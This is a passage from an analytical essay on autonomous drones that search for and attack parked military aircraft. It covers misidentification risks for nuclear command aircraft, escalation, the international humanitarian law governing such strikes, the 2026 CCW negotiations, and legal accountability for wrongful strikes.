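The treaty's rule on distinguishable versions reflected the fact that an aircraft's type doesn't settle whether it has a nuclear role. A detector can't determine whether a Tu-95 is carrying nuclear weapons or whether its unit trains to use them. CSIS estimates that Russia has 58 Tu-95s, about 52 of them in the strategic nuclear force, but a weapon programmed to find Tu-95s would treat all 58 alike.

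This matters more for aircraft whose nuclear role an attacker might not suspect than for Russian bombers. Attackers know that most Tu-95s have a nuclear role, and Podvig says that Russian bombers fly their patrols without live nuclear weapons.

Two of the most important American examples are built on airliner airframes and look much like airliners. The E-4B is a Boeing 747 that serves as an airborne command post, from which the president or defence secretary could direct forces if an enemy destroyed command centres on the ground. The E-6B, based on the Boeing 707, relays orders to ballistic missile submarines and can take over the launch of land-based missiles. Acton's concern about command systems applies directly to these aircraft. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he examined how attacks on dual-use systems in a conventional war could weaken the victim's nuclear command.

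Detectors recognise the 747 unusually well, but that wouldn't help them tell an E-4B from a cargo aircraft or an airliner, because "747" is the correct label for all three. Developers could train a detector to look for the E-4B's extra antenna housings, but only if they thought of doing so and had enough pictures.

The E-6B is easy to mistake for the KC-135 tanker, a type of military target that Iran has already attacked. Both are four-engined Boeings from the same family of designs, and they look much alike from above. Suppose an attacker sends ten search-and-attack drones to a base with ten KC-135s and one E-6B, and the detector labels all eleven "KC-135". If each drone independently picks an aircraft at random, it has a 9% chance of choosing the E-6B, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 61%.

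The US Navy plans to replace the E-6B command aircraft with the E-130J, which may be even harder to tell apart from ordinary transports because it is built on the C-130.

A pilot watching the video can't see an aircraft's mission either, but planners who choose individual aircraft can check which unit owns each one.

### Nobody can call it back

If the link to a weapon fails, nobody can call off the attack if the war stops while the weapon is in flight. Missiles have the same problem, but a ballistic missile lands within about half an hour. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would need about four and a half hours to cover the 800 kilometres flown in the 2026 attack on Engels, and more than ten hours to reach Olenya from Ukraine.

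Orders can change during the hours that a drone flies without a communications link. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul on 2 June 2025, the day after the bomber attack. They did not agree on a ceasefire, but if they had, any such drones already on their way would have broken it hours later. Russia would have had to decide whether Ukraine had lost control of a few drones or had negotiated in bad faith.

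The problem also arises when no ceasefire is expected. An ally may demand restraint, or intelligence may show that the bombers now carry nuclear weapons, making an attack far more dangerous than it was at launch. Pilots with a working link can break off the attack in either case.

A time limit on the weapon's permission to attack reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The limit must last at least as long as the flight for the weapon to attack, so a weapon sent to a distant base still can't be recalled for hours. A lock-on drone that loses its signal near the target can't be recalled either, but only for its last seconds.

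### A mistake can look deliberate

Suppose the drones in the tanker example destroy the E-6B. American commanders would know they had lost part of their nuclear command system, but not that the detector had no label for that aircraft. The attacker could blame a software error, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. The Americans would have little reason to believe this explanation unless the attacker handed over its software and flight records.

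The evidence from the scene might even make an accidental strike look intentional. Drones that use the same detector can misidentify aircraft in the same way, and repeated hits look more deliberate than a single stray hit.

Mistakes of this kind can increase *p* in Schelling's model, the chance of an attack that neither side's leaders want. A mistaken strike on one bomber could make the victim think further attacks are more likely, even though it falls short of the all-out attack in his model. Calm leaders can tolerate some increase in *p* without changing course, but nervous leaders may not, and they would be judging the strike within hours, long before investigators finished examining the wreckage.

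Starchak asks how anyone would identify the organiser of an attack if nobody claimed responsibility. That question didn't arise in June 2025 because Ukraine announced its part in the attack almost at once. In a crisis among several nuclear powers, it could become the most urgent question if the drones were unmarked, since there would be no pilots to trace.

### More bases at once

Search-and-attack drones would need far fewer pilots than Ukraine used in June 2025, so a country could attack more bases with the same number of people. Chatham House expects such attacks to become easier to carry out over wider areas as drones become more autonomous, and says many other states and armed groups have access to versions of the technology.

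Russia has few airfields where it can base its largest bombers. According to Starchak, the Tu-95 and Tu-160 need a runway of at least 3,000 metres, which only about a quarter of Russia's roughly 100 military airfields have, and only four airfields were suitable as permanent bases. Ukrainian attacks on Engels had led Russia to move some bombers to Belaya and Olenya, two of the bases Ukraine struck in June 2025.

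Attacking more bases at once raises *h*, what a surprise attack would achieve. Researchers at RAND argued in a paper on AI and nuclear war that a system for tracking and targeting nuclear forces "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than a working one. For example, a government that wrongly believed an enemy's drones could find all its bombers might disperse them in a crisis, and the enemy could interpret the dispersal as preparation for an attack.

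Someone still has to bring the drones within range, which is a bigger obstacle to such an attack than making them autonomous. Better recognition software would not have saved the drones that exploded on the way to Ukrainka.

### What RAND's wargame found

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, used a wargame to study how autonomous systems might affect escalation. Players acted for governments in an imagined future crisis in East Asia. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had.

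A single wargame can show how escalation might happen, but not how often it would. Its players don't face real nuclear retaliation, and the organisers decide beforehand what the machines can do. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios.

The speed of automated systems is also a weak reason to worry about attacks on parked bombers in particular. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* surveys warnings about "flash wars", in which machines react to each other faster than people can follow. But a drone attack on an airfield takes hours to arrive, and a nuclear response would still need a human decision.

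The finding about signals is more relevant. A government may require human approval to show restraint, or give its drones more freedom to show resolve. But an opponent can't tell from the drone itself which setting it has, so the opponent may miss the signal or misread it.

### How much of the risk comes from autonomy?

Sceptics can point out that Russia's deterrent hardly depends on bombers. According to CSIS, bombers are assigned 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, about 21%. Most of the others are on land-based missiles and submarines. Starchak puts bombers at 12 to 13% of Russia's nuclear delivery vehicles.

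The June 2025 attack destroyed seven Tu-95s out of about 65 bombers in Russia's strategic nuclear force. If those bombers shared their 586 warheads evenly, the seven could have delivered about 63, or 2% of the strategic total. Even if Russia lost every bomber, it would still have more than 2,200 strategic warheads on other weapons, so the fear of losing its ability to retaliate would give it little reason to fire nuclear weapons.

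This is a strong argument about Russian bombers, but it doesn't cover everything a drone could hit. Starchak warns that similar operations could target submarines in port and missile launchers at known positions. The argument also doesn't apply to command aircraft, because a state needs working communications to use its submarines and missiles. A country that relied mainly on aircraft to deliver its nuclear weapons could also lose much more of its nuclear force in an attack on parked planes.

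The slower effects may matter more than immediate retaliation. Starchak thinks Russia might make up for lost bombers by adding to its missiles or submarines. Without inspections to check the numbers, the United States might assume the worst and build more weapons in response.

Sceptics can also argue that a piloted attack carries much the same risk of escalation, and the 2025 attack supports this view. The drones hit nuclear-capable aircraft at bases thousands of kilometres apart. The attack already had most of what makes such strikes dangerous, even though people probably chose every target. The decision to attack nuclear-capable aircraft seems to matter more than whether a person or software steers the drone.

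Autonomy adds the most escalation risk when a weapon flies for a long time without a communications link and then reaches a base where an aircraft with a nuclear command role may be parked among similar-looking aircraft. Commanders can avoid much of this added risk by keeping such weapons away from those bases, if they know which bases those are. But command aircraft move so that an enemy can't be sure where they are, and a list of those bases that was correct at launch may be wrong ten hours later.

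## What does the law require, and what are states negotiating?

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), whether an attack is lawful depends on the target's military role, the harm to civilians that the attacker expects, and the care the attacker takes to check both. Being able to carry nuclear weapons doesn't give a bomber extra protection. These rules apply to every weapon, but states wrote most of them before software could choose a target. Since 2014, states have been discussing whether to add rules specifically for weapons that use such software.

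The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it, so it applies to their attacks on each other's airfields.

### Is the aircraft a military objective?

Under Article 52, an attacker may strike an object only if it is a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that is military in itself, such as a tank, qualifies by nature. Use means the object's current function, and purpose means what its owner plans to do with it.

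A Tu-95 in service meets both conditions even if it is unarmed and empty. A cargo airline's Il-76 meets them only if it is helping the military, for instance by carrying ammunition, or is about to. If an attacker is unsure whether a normally civilian object is helping the military, Article 52 requires the attacker to treat it as civilian. A detector's confidence score of 0.95 for "Il-76" doesn't measure this uncertainty, because it is based on the aircraft's shape, not its cargo or owner.

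An aircraft attacked because of a wrong label may still be a military objective. In the earlier example of a base with 100 aircraft, ten of them Tu-95s, the detector correctly reported 9.5 Tu-95s on average and mislabelled 4.5 other aircraft as Tu-95s. If the other 90 aircraft all belong to the air force and none is a medical aircraft, all 14 reports are of military objectives, although 32% are of the wrong type. If nine of the 90 are civilian and the detector mistakes them for Tu-95s as often as it does the others, about 3% of its reports are of civilian aircraft.

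### Civilians beside the aircraft

Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no formula for this comparison. Destroying a Russian heavy bomber is a large advantage because Russia has few of them and can't replace its Tu-95s. A small drone carries a small warhead, so the danger to civilians would often be low, unless the bomber was full of fuel or had missiles under its wings.

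Harm to soldiers who service the aircraft doesn't count as civilian harm. Harm to civilian mechanics, fuel drivers and builders does, even on a military base, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers disagree about whether harm to civilians who accept work at a military target should count for less.

A commander who sends a search-and-attack drone has to make this judgement before launch, for every aircraft the drone might attack. Suppose one Tu-95 stands on a remote part of the base and another stands beside a hangar where 40 civilian contractors work. It could be lawful to attack the first but excessive to attack the second. An order to hit "any Tu-95" covers both, so the commander would have to exclude the hangar area from the search.

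The Protocol also requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one whose destruction is expected to endanger civilians least. A drone that picks the aircraft with the highest score doesn't follow this rule. It might select a bomber by a hangar just because the light is better there.

It is harder to say whether such an order is specific enough. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at "a specific military objective". A defender of the order could argue that every Tu-95 on the apron is a military objective, so it doesn't matter which one the drone hits. A critic could answer that the commander has specified a description rather than an objective. The defender's argument is convincing if the apron holds only bombers, but gets weaker the more civilian aircraft and look-alikes are parked there. The Protocol doesn't set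 an error rate above which an attack becomes indiscriminate.

### Checking the target and calling off the attack

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A planner who has satellite pictures from the morning of the attack therefore can't ignore them and leave the drone to verify the target.

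Planners must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. If a lock-on drone could destroy the same bomber with less danger to civilians, they should use it. A long stretch without a radio link would be a good reason to use search-and-attack, but saving a few pilots probably wouldn't be.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a weapon has no communication link, the people who launched it can't learn this after launch. On a narrow reading, they therefore don't breach the duty if the attack continues. On a stricter reading, choosing a weapon they can't monitor doesn't release them from the duty, because Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

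Militaries have long used cruise missiles that they could not recall after launch, which supports the narrow reading. But someone normally verified the particular target before launch. With a search-and-attack drone, the last person to check knows only the aircraft type and the search area, and may have checked ten hours before the strike. Keeping a communications link to the drone would let a supervisor cancel the attack, though they may have only seconds to do so.

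### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For a weapon that recognises aircraft, a serious review would cover which types the detector can identify, how it performs in snow and against decoys, and what it does with an aircraft that isn't on any list.

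The state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result. The Protocol doesn't specify when a software update creates a new weapon. New disguises call for rapid retraining, and a detector that a unit retrains overnight is slightly different from the one the lawyers reviewed. For example, adding pictures of aircraft with tyres on their wings may also change how often the detector mistakes an An-12 for a C-130.

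### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, so its text did not bind any of the three main countries in the 2026 Iran war.

They still have to follow customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The ICRC's 2005 study *Customary International Humanitarian Law* concluded that the rules on military objectives, proportionality, target verification and cancelling attacks are all customary. The United States disputed some of the study's methods, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has versions of the same basic rules.

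The duty to review new weapons is less settled. The Pentagon has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed. According to an automatic UN transcript from September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that any rule on legal reviews in the text under discussion applied to each state only as far as that state's existing obligations went. She added that accepting the text did not mean accepting its rules as customary law.

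### Medical and civil aircraft

The fullest guide to how these rules apply to aircraft is the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), which a group of experts wrote for a Harvard University programme. It isn't binding, but it was meant to restate existing law.

The Harvard manual treats all enemy military aircraft as military objectives by nature, with a few exceptions. The most important exception is medical aircraft, which the authorities have assigned exclusively to transporting or treating the wounded and sick, or to carrying medical staff and supplies. The assignment can be temporary, so an air force C-130 might be protected one day and a lawful target the next, even though its outline is the same.

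Under the First Geneva Convention, medical aircraft should have the red cross or another recognised emblem on their upper, lower and side surfaces. Training a system to hold fire when it detects an emblem would be a sensible safeguard, but snow could cover the emblem. According to the Harvard manual, the emblem only helps others identify the aircraft. The protection comes from the medical assignment, so an aircraft without an emblem may also be protected.

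Civil aircraft are civilian objects unless their use or purpose makes them military objectives. Under the manual, an airliner at a civilian airport is presumed to be carrying civilian passengers if there is doubt. A drone searching for a military aircraft type could still attack the airliner if the drone's detector had no class for airliners.

### The case for allowing these weapons

There is a good case for letting an autonomous weapon find and attack parked bombers, and part of it comes from the ICRC, which wants tight limits on such weapons. In August 2026 it proposed restricting these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus. If an army uses the bus to carry troops and it returns to civilian service before the strike, a weapon that still has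 it on its target list would hit a civilian object. Tanks, warships and military radars present a "significantly lower risk" of this because they rarely change status.

A Tu-95 fits this reasoning very well. No airline flies one, and it normally stands on a military base, behind a fence and some distance from houses. The ICRC's other main proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine might attack someone who is wounded or surrendering. Neither the ban nor that concern would apply to a drone that looks only for aircraft.

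An autonomous drone may also do less harm than a ballistic missile, because a small warhead that hits one bomber endangers fewer people than a missile aimed at the whole apron. The United States argued more generally in a 2018 paper to the UN talks that autonomy could help reduce civilian casualties. The Harpy is also a precedent for attacking anything that belongs to a military class.

This argument holds only if the aircraft's type is enough to establish that the target is military. That is nearly true for a Tu-95, but not for some other types on the apron.

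### Il-76s, C-130s and shared airports

Air forces and cargo airlines both fly the Il-76, and the World Food Programme has chartered Il-76s to drop food in South Sudan. Suppose an airport has 20 of them, eight belonging to the air force and 12 to cargo airlines that do no military work. A detector that recognises the type perfectly but picks one at random has a 60% chance of picking a civilian aircraft.

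Paint does not reliably distinguish military from civilian aircraft, because some Russian military Il-76s have flown in the colours of Aeroflot, the country's main airline. The attacker needs to know who operates each aircraft and what it is being used for. If planners know this, they can assign each drone a specific aircraft, so the drone does not have to select its own target.

The civil airport at Pskov, in north-western Russia, for example, shares a runway with a military regiment of Il-76s, and in August 2023 drones damaged or destroyed several of the regiment's aircraft there. A runway that bombers or military transports use can be a military objective, but that doesn't make the passenger terminal or a parked airliner one. Article 58 requires the defender to keep military objectives away from dense civilian areas as far as feasible, but the attacker's duties stay the same if the defender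 fails to do so.

Cargo airlines fly a civil version of the C-130, the L-100, but most C-130s are military, so an enemy's C-130 usually counts as a military objective by nature, even when it is delivering food. Any aid workers on board would still count as civilians in the proportionality judgement. But dozens of countries fly the C-130, and one at a foreign airport may belong to a neutral country. The ICRC's limit would be a weak safeguard for these aircraft unless the weapon's users also checked who owned the aircraft.

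The second half of Article 52 requires that destroying a target offer a definite military advantage, which destroying a retired aircraft may not. Destroying the engineless A-50 at Ivanovo could have offered one if Russia was keeping it for scarce parts. Destroying a stripped bomber awaiting scrapping would offer none, although an attacker who reasonably believed it was in service would not have broken the rule. The Tu-95 at the Poltava museum has the same outline as one that launches missiles, but it is a civilian object and might qualify as cultural property.

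So the argument from nature supports a fairly narrowly limited weapon, which would search only for aircraft types that no civilian operator flies, on an apron that planners had recently checked.

### What the Pentagon requires

The United States applies its own policy on top of the law. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though people often read it that way. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, so a commander can exercise that judgement before launch by choosing the type of target, the area and the time.

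The directive has stricter requirements for testing. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against an opponent using realistic countermeasures. For a drone that attacks parked bombers, the tests should include tyres on wings, painted silhouettes and snow. The weapon also has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and stop or request instructions if it can't. Engineers have to test it again after a software change.

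Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, and for non-lethal weapons used against equipment. A drone that searches an enemy airfield and blows up a parked bomber fits neither exception. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

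All of this is policy, which the Pentagon can change without a vote in Congress and foreign governments can't enforce. The update President Trump ordered in June 2026 is overdue, so the 2023 text still applies unless the Pentagon has secretly replaced it.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, open to all members, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible rules for autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

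UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July 2026 and a revised draft of 3 September. The group adopted the final version the following night.

Before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how members understood the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, it covers a weapon that is given only a class of targets and selects which objects to attack. It excludes a weapon that attacks a "specific group of targets" that people have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. A weapon sent to hit "any Tu-95 you find" is therefore covered, but one sent to hit "those two bombers" is not. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

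The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its main purpose. A drone with both a lock-on mode and a search-and-attack mode would seem to count as an autonomous weapon whichever mode its pilot chose. This reading would avoid the need to prove afterwards which mode was on, but it would also cover many drones that people steer to a target they have picked. Türkiye stressed in the same meeting that the definition was only descriptive.

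According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on late changes:

- The text now refers only to IHL, where the draft had covered all international law.
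- References to the design and development of weapons are gone.
- So are ethical considerations.
- The words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability no longer appear.

According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post reported that a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets was also deleted. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary of the Post's story for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that Russia and the United States each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

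Another requirement may partly make up for the loss of "reliability". In his summary for the CCW's members, In den Bosch said the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That requirement would be hard to meet when sending a drone to a snowy airfield if nobody had tested its detector in snow. A rule on reliability would still have been clearer, because users can understand that a detector is often wrong and decide to use it anyway.

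The deleted review of targets could have made a much larger difference, depending on its exact wording, which neither news story gives. If a person had to look at each aircraft before the strike, drones that search and attack on their own would instead have had to propose targets and wait for approval. A review of the target list before launch would have changed little.

谭 notes that some of the deleted passages resemble requirements in Directive 3000.09. The United States may have wanted to keep its own rules without accepting an international version of them. It may also have wanted to be free to relax the directive during the revision. Both explanations fit the public evidence.

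The ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature had already disappeared before the September deletions. According to the ICRC, the limit was in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, but not in the July 2026 draft.

### The vote in New York and the mandate from Geneva

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

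A year earlier, the full UN General Assembly had adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. It asked the experts only to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations". Support therefore held steady while the request became stronger. But the 2026 resolution refers to "an instrument", which could be voluntary, so the 163 votes don't show that 163 states want a binding treaty.

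The number of states that want a legally binding instrument has risen rapidly and now seems to be about 100. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted just over 40 states ready to negotiate at the start of the experts' March session and more than 70 by the end. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 midway through the CCW's Review Conference in November. These are campaigners' counts and don't all measure quite the same commitment, but Khaama Press relays a similar Reuters figure of around 100.

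That conference, which meets about every five years, had to decide what the experts should do next. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted a draft treaty in 2027, after 25 days of negotiations. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference adopted neither plan. It ended on 21 November with a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The experts are to develop, by consensus, an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reports that "develop" replaced "negotiate" because some delegations objected to the stronger word.

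Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, says that Russia led the opposition and delayed the talks from the first day, while American delegates looked for a compromise. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

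### Where states stand, and why

Russia explained its reasons in September, when members discussed the experts' report. Its delegate said that IHL already applies fully to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further bans or limits, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide its form.

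The United States likewise argues that existing law is enough, and Løvold reports that both countries prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Their position has some merit, because the rules on verification and proportionality already prohibit the worst attacks on an airfield, such as sending a drone to hit any Il-76 at an airport full of civilian ones. New rules also would not help if a state was already ignoring these.

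But for an attack on parked bombers, the existing rules don't settle whether a type of aircraft is a specific enough target, how long a commander's check remains valid, or how many errors are too many. If each state also decides for itself what human control means, Russia could count an officer entering "Tu-95" and a set of coordinates as human control, while another state could require a person to see each aircraft.

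Austria made this point in September when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It also said another round of discussion without a goal wouldn't resolve the remaining disagreements. Other supporters of a treaty point to accountability, because IHL places duties on states and people rather than machines, as In den Bosch told Reuters in an interview carried by ThePrint. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

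Several governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states had supported a new protocol or were open to one. Türkiye's position is clear, since its delegate said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The same article lists Ukraine, China and Iran as supportive or open. Ukraine and Iran have both attacked parked aircraft with drones, so their governments evidently don't think a protocol would take away a weapon they need, or they expect it to allow such attacks.

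### What each proposal would change on the apron

The table compares two orders for a drone. The first is to hit any Tu-95 on a military apron that planners have checked. The second is to hit any Il-76 at an airport where cargo airlines also park their own Il-76s.

| Rule | Any Tu-95 on the military apron | Any Il-76 at the shared airport |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Can be lawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
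| Directive 3000.09 | Needs senior approval, testing and legal review | Should fail the legal review |
| Experts' text of September 2026, if binding | Allowed with human control, in a form that remains open | Not allowed, because users can't limit the effects |
| ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A person reviews each aircraft before the strike | Allowed only with a working link | Allowed only if the reviewer knows who operates the aircraft |

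Only the last rule would stop the first attack if the drone had no communications link. The ICRC's limit would make the law simpler to apply, because a reviewer could reject "Il-76" as a target profile before launch without assessing proportionality. Searching for and attacking bombers would remain lawful. Since 2021, the ICRC has also recommended that states limit how long and over what area such weapons operate, and restrict their use where civilians are present. For a drone that flies ten hours to a distant base, a strict time limit could matter more than any rule about the kind of target.

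A January test of a Swedish drone suggests how much a drone could decide for itself under "human control". TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's limits and started it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. Türkiye's delegate told the experts that their text does not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On that reading, a drone could rank bombers parked on an apron in the same way.

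A new protocol would bind only the states that accept it. If the CCW talks fail, supporters could negotiate through the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or among themselves, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States could stay out of either treaty. A state that joined might then leave during a war with one that hadn't. In 2025, Ukraine moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, partly because Russia had never joined.

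## Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Suppose an air force sends a search-and-attack drone to an airport shared by an enemy regiment and a cargo airline, both of which fly Il-76 transports. The commander sets the drone to attack any Il-76 it finds on the military apron within six hours. That morning's satellite picture shows seven Il-76s there, all belonging to the regiment. After the launch, the airline's stands fill up and the airport parks one of the airline's Il-76s on the military apron. The drone, by then out of contact, selects that aircraft and destroys it, killing two civilian ground crew.

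The detector labelled the aircraft correctly, so a recognition error can't be blamed for the deaths. Probably nobody has committed a war crime. The state that sent the drone is most likely to answer for the deaths, but only if someone can prove it broke a rule, and even then it may be able to avoid paying.

### What a war crimes prosecutor would have to prove

The charge would be intentionally attacking civilians or a civilian object. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires a prosecutor to prove that the accused acted with "intent and knowledge", unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists, in this case that the aircraft was civilian.

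The court's judges have read "will occur" as near certainty, so knowing about a risk isn't enough. Suppose intelligence reports showed that a civilian Il-76 used the military apron one day in ten. On those days it would be one of eight aircraft there, so if the drone picked one at random, each launch would have a 1 in 80 chance (0.1 × 1/8) of hitting it. A commander who knew that figure still wouldn't have known that the drone would hit a civilian aircraft.

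Other courts may accept a lower standard of fault. Crootof (2016) explains in *War torts* that war crimes must be "willful", which can mean intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. Whether a risk of 1 in 80 is reckless depends partly on the alternatives. It looks much more reckless if the commander had a lock-on drone that could have done the same job.

An official who approves 400 such launches on separate days is in a different position, because the chance that at least one will hit a civilian aircraft is about 99%. But every air force that fights a long campaign knows that some of its bombs will kill civilians by mistake, and courts have not treated that general knowledge as an intention to attack civilians.

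Intent was hard to prove before autonomous weapons existed. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

### The labellers, the developer and the tester

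The people who labelled the training pictures identified the Il-76s correctly, and they may not have known that the pictures were for a weapon. A prosecutor would have to show that they meant to help commit a crime, and a negligence suit would require a mistake, which they did not make. Even if one of them had mislabelled a picture, it would be hard to show that one label among thousands changed what the detector did.

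The developer knew that the detector could not distinguish a military Il-76 from a civilian one, but that doesn't mean the developer wanted civilians to die. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that it would usually be unreasonable to punish a programmer or manufacturer, who might not foresee the wrongful act.

A civil suit would have to show that the weapon was a defective product. The weapon had no manufacturing defect, because it worked as designed. The families could argue that the design was defective because the software didn't check for airline markings. According to Human Rights Watch, such claims are hard to win because the software is complex and there may be no similar weapon to compare it with.

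The tester measured how often the detector found Il-76s but did not measure how often those Il-76s belonged to an airline. If nobody had asked the tester to measure the second rate, the tester did the job properly. A tester who hid a bad result could face punishment for hiding it, but a war crimes prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

### The American contractor defence

A company that supplied the drone to the US military would have a further defence. It comes from *Boyle* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because, his father argued, his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required that. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates the rule, a supplier isn't liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

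- The government approved precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about the dangers involved.

Suppose the specification set a minimum recall for Il-76s but did not mention airline markings. The drone would resemble the air conditioner in one of the court's examples, where the government specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. The company could have added a check for markings without breaking its contract, so the defence would probably fail. If the military had considered the check and rejected it because it slowed the detector, the defence would probably succeed, provided the company had warned about civilian Il-76s. Companies therefore have a reason to put such warnings in writing, where they also serve as evidence of what the military knew.

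Another defence covers combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and the makers of Aegis, the ship's air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directed force. The judges noted that the airliner had taken off from a joint civil and military airport, was flying in the area of a combat zone, and had not told the ship it was civilian. The first fact also applies to the cargo aircraft.

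The US Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection from lawsuits in Hencely v. Fluor. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was severely injured in 2016 when a Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield. The justices voted six to three to let his negligence suit go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. Human Rights Watch's 2015 claim that manufacturers are immune from civil suits over wartime acts is now too broad.

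It is unclear how much of the Koohi ruling survives. The military decided to launch the drone, but the company may have decided to leave out a check for markings. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in an August 2026 analysis of the ruling.

### The commander and the operator

The commander chose the aircraft type, the area and the six-hour limit, and so had the best chance of preventing the deaths. If the commander didn't read available reports of civilian aircraft on the apron, that could breach the duty to verify targets. The breach might justify a reprimand, like the one an Army board recommended after a Patriot missile shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, but carelessness alone wouldn't make the commander a war criminal.

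American officers once risked paying for such mistakes themselves. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a neutral Danish ship, although he had acted in good faith on orders from the Secretary of the Navy. Since 1988 a federal statute has generally redirected such claims from the individual to the government.

Command responsibility might offer another route. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than the knowledge Article 30 requires.

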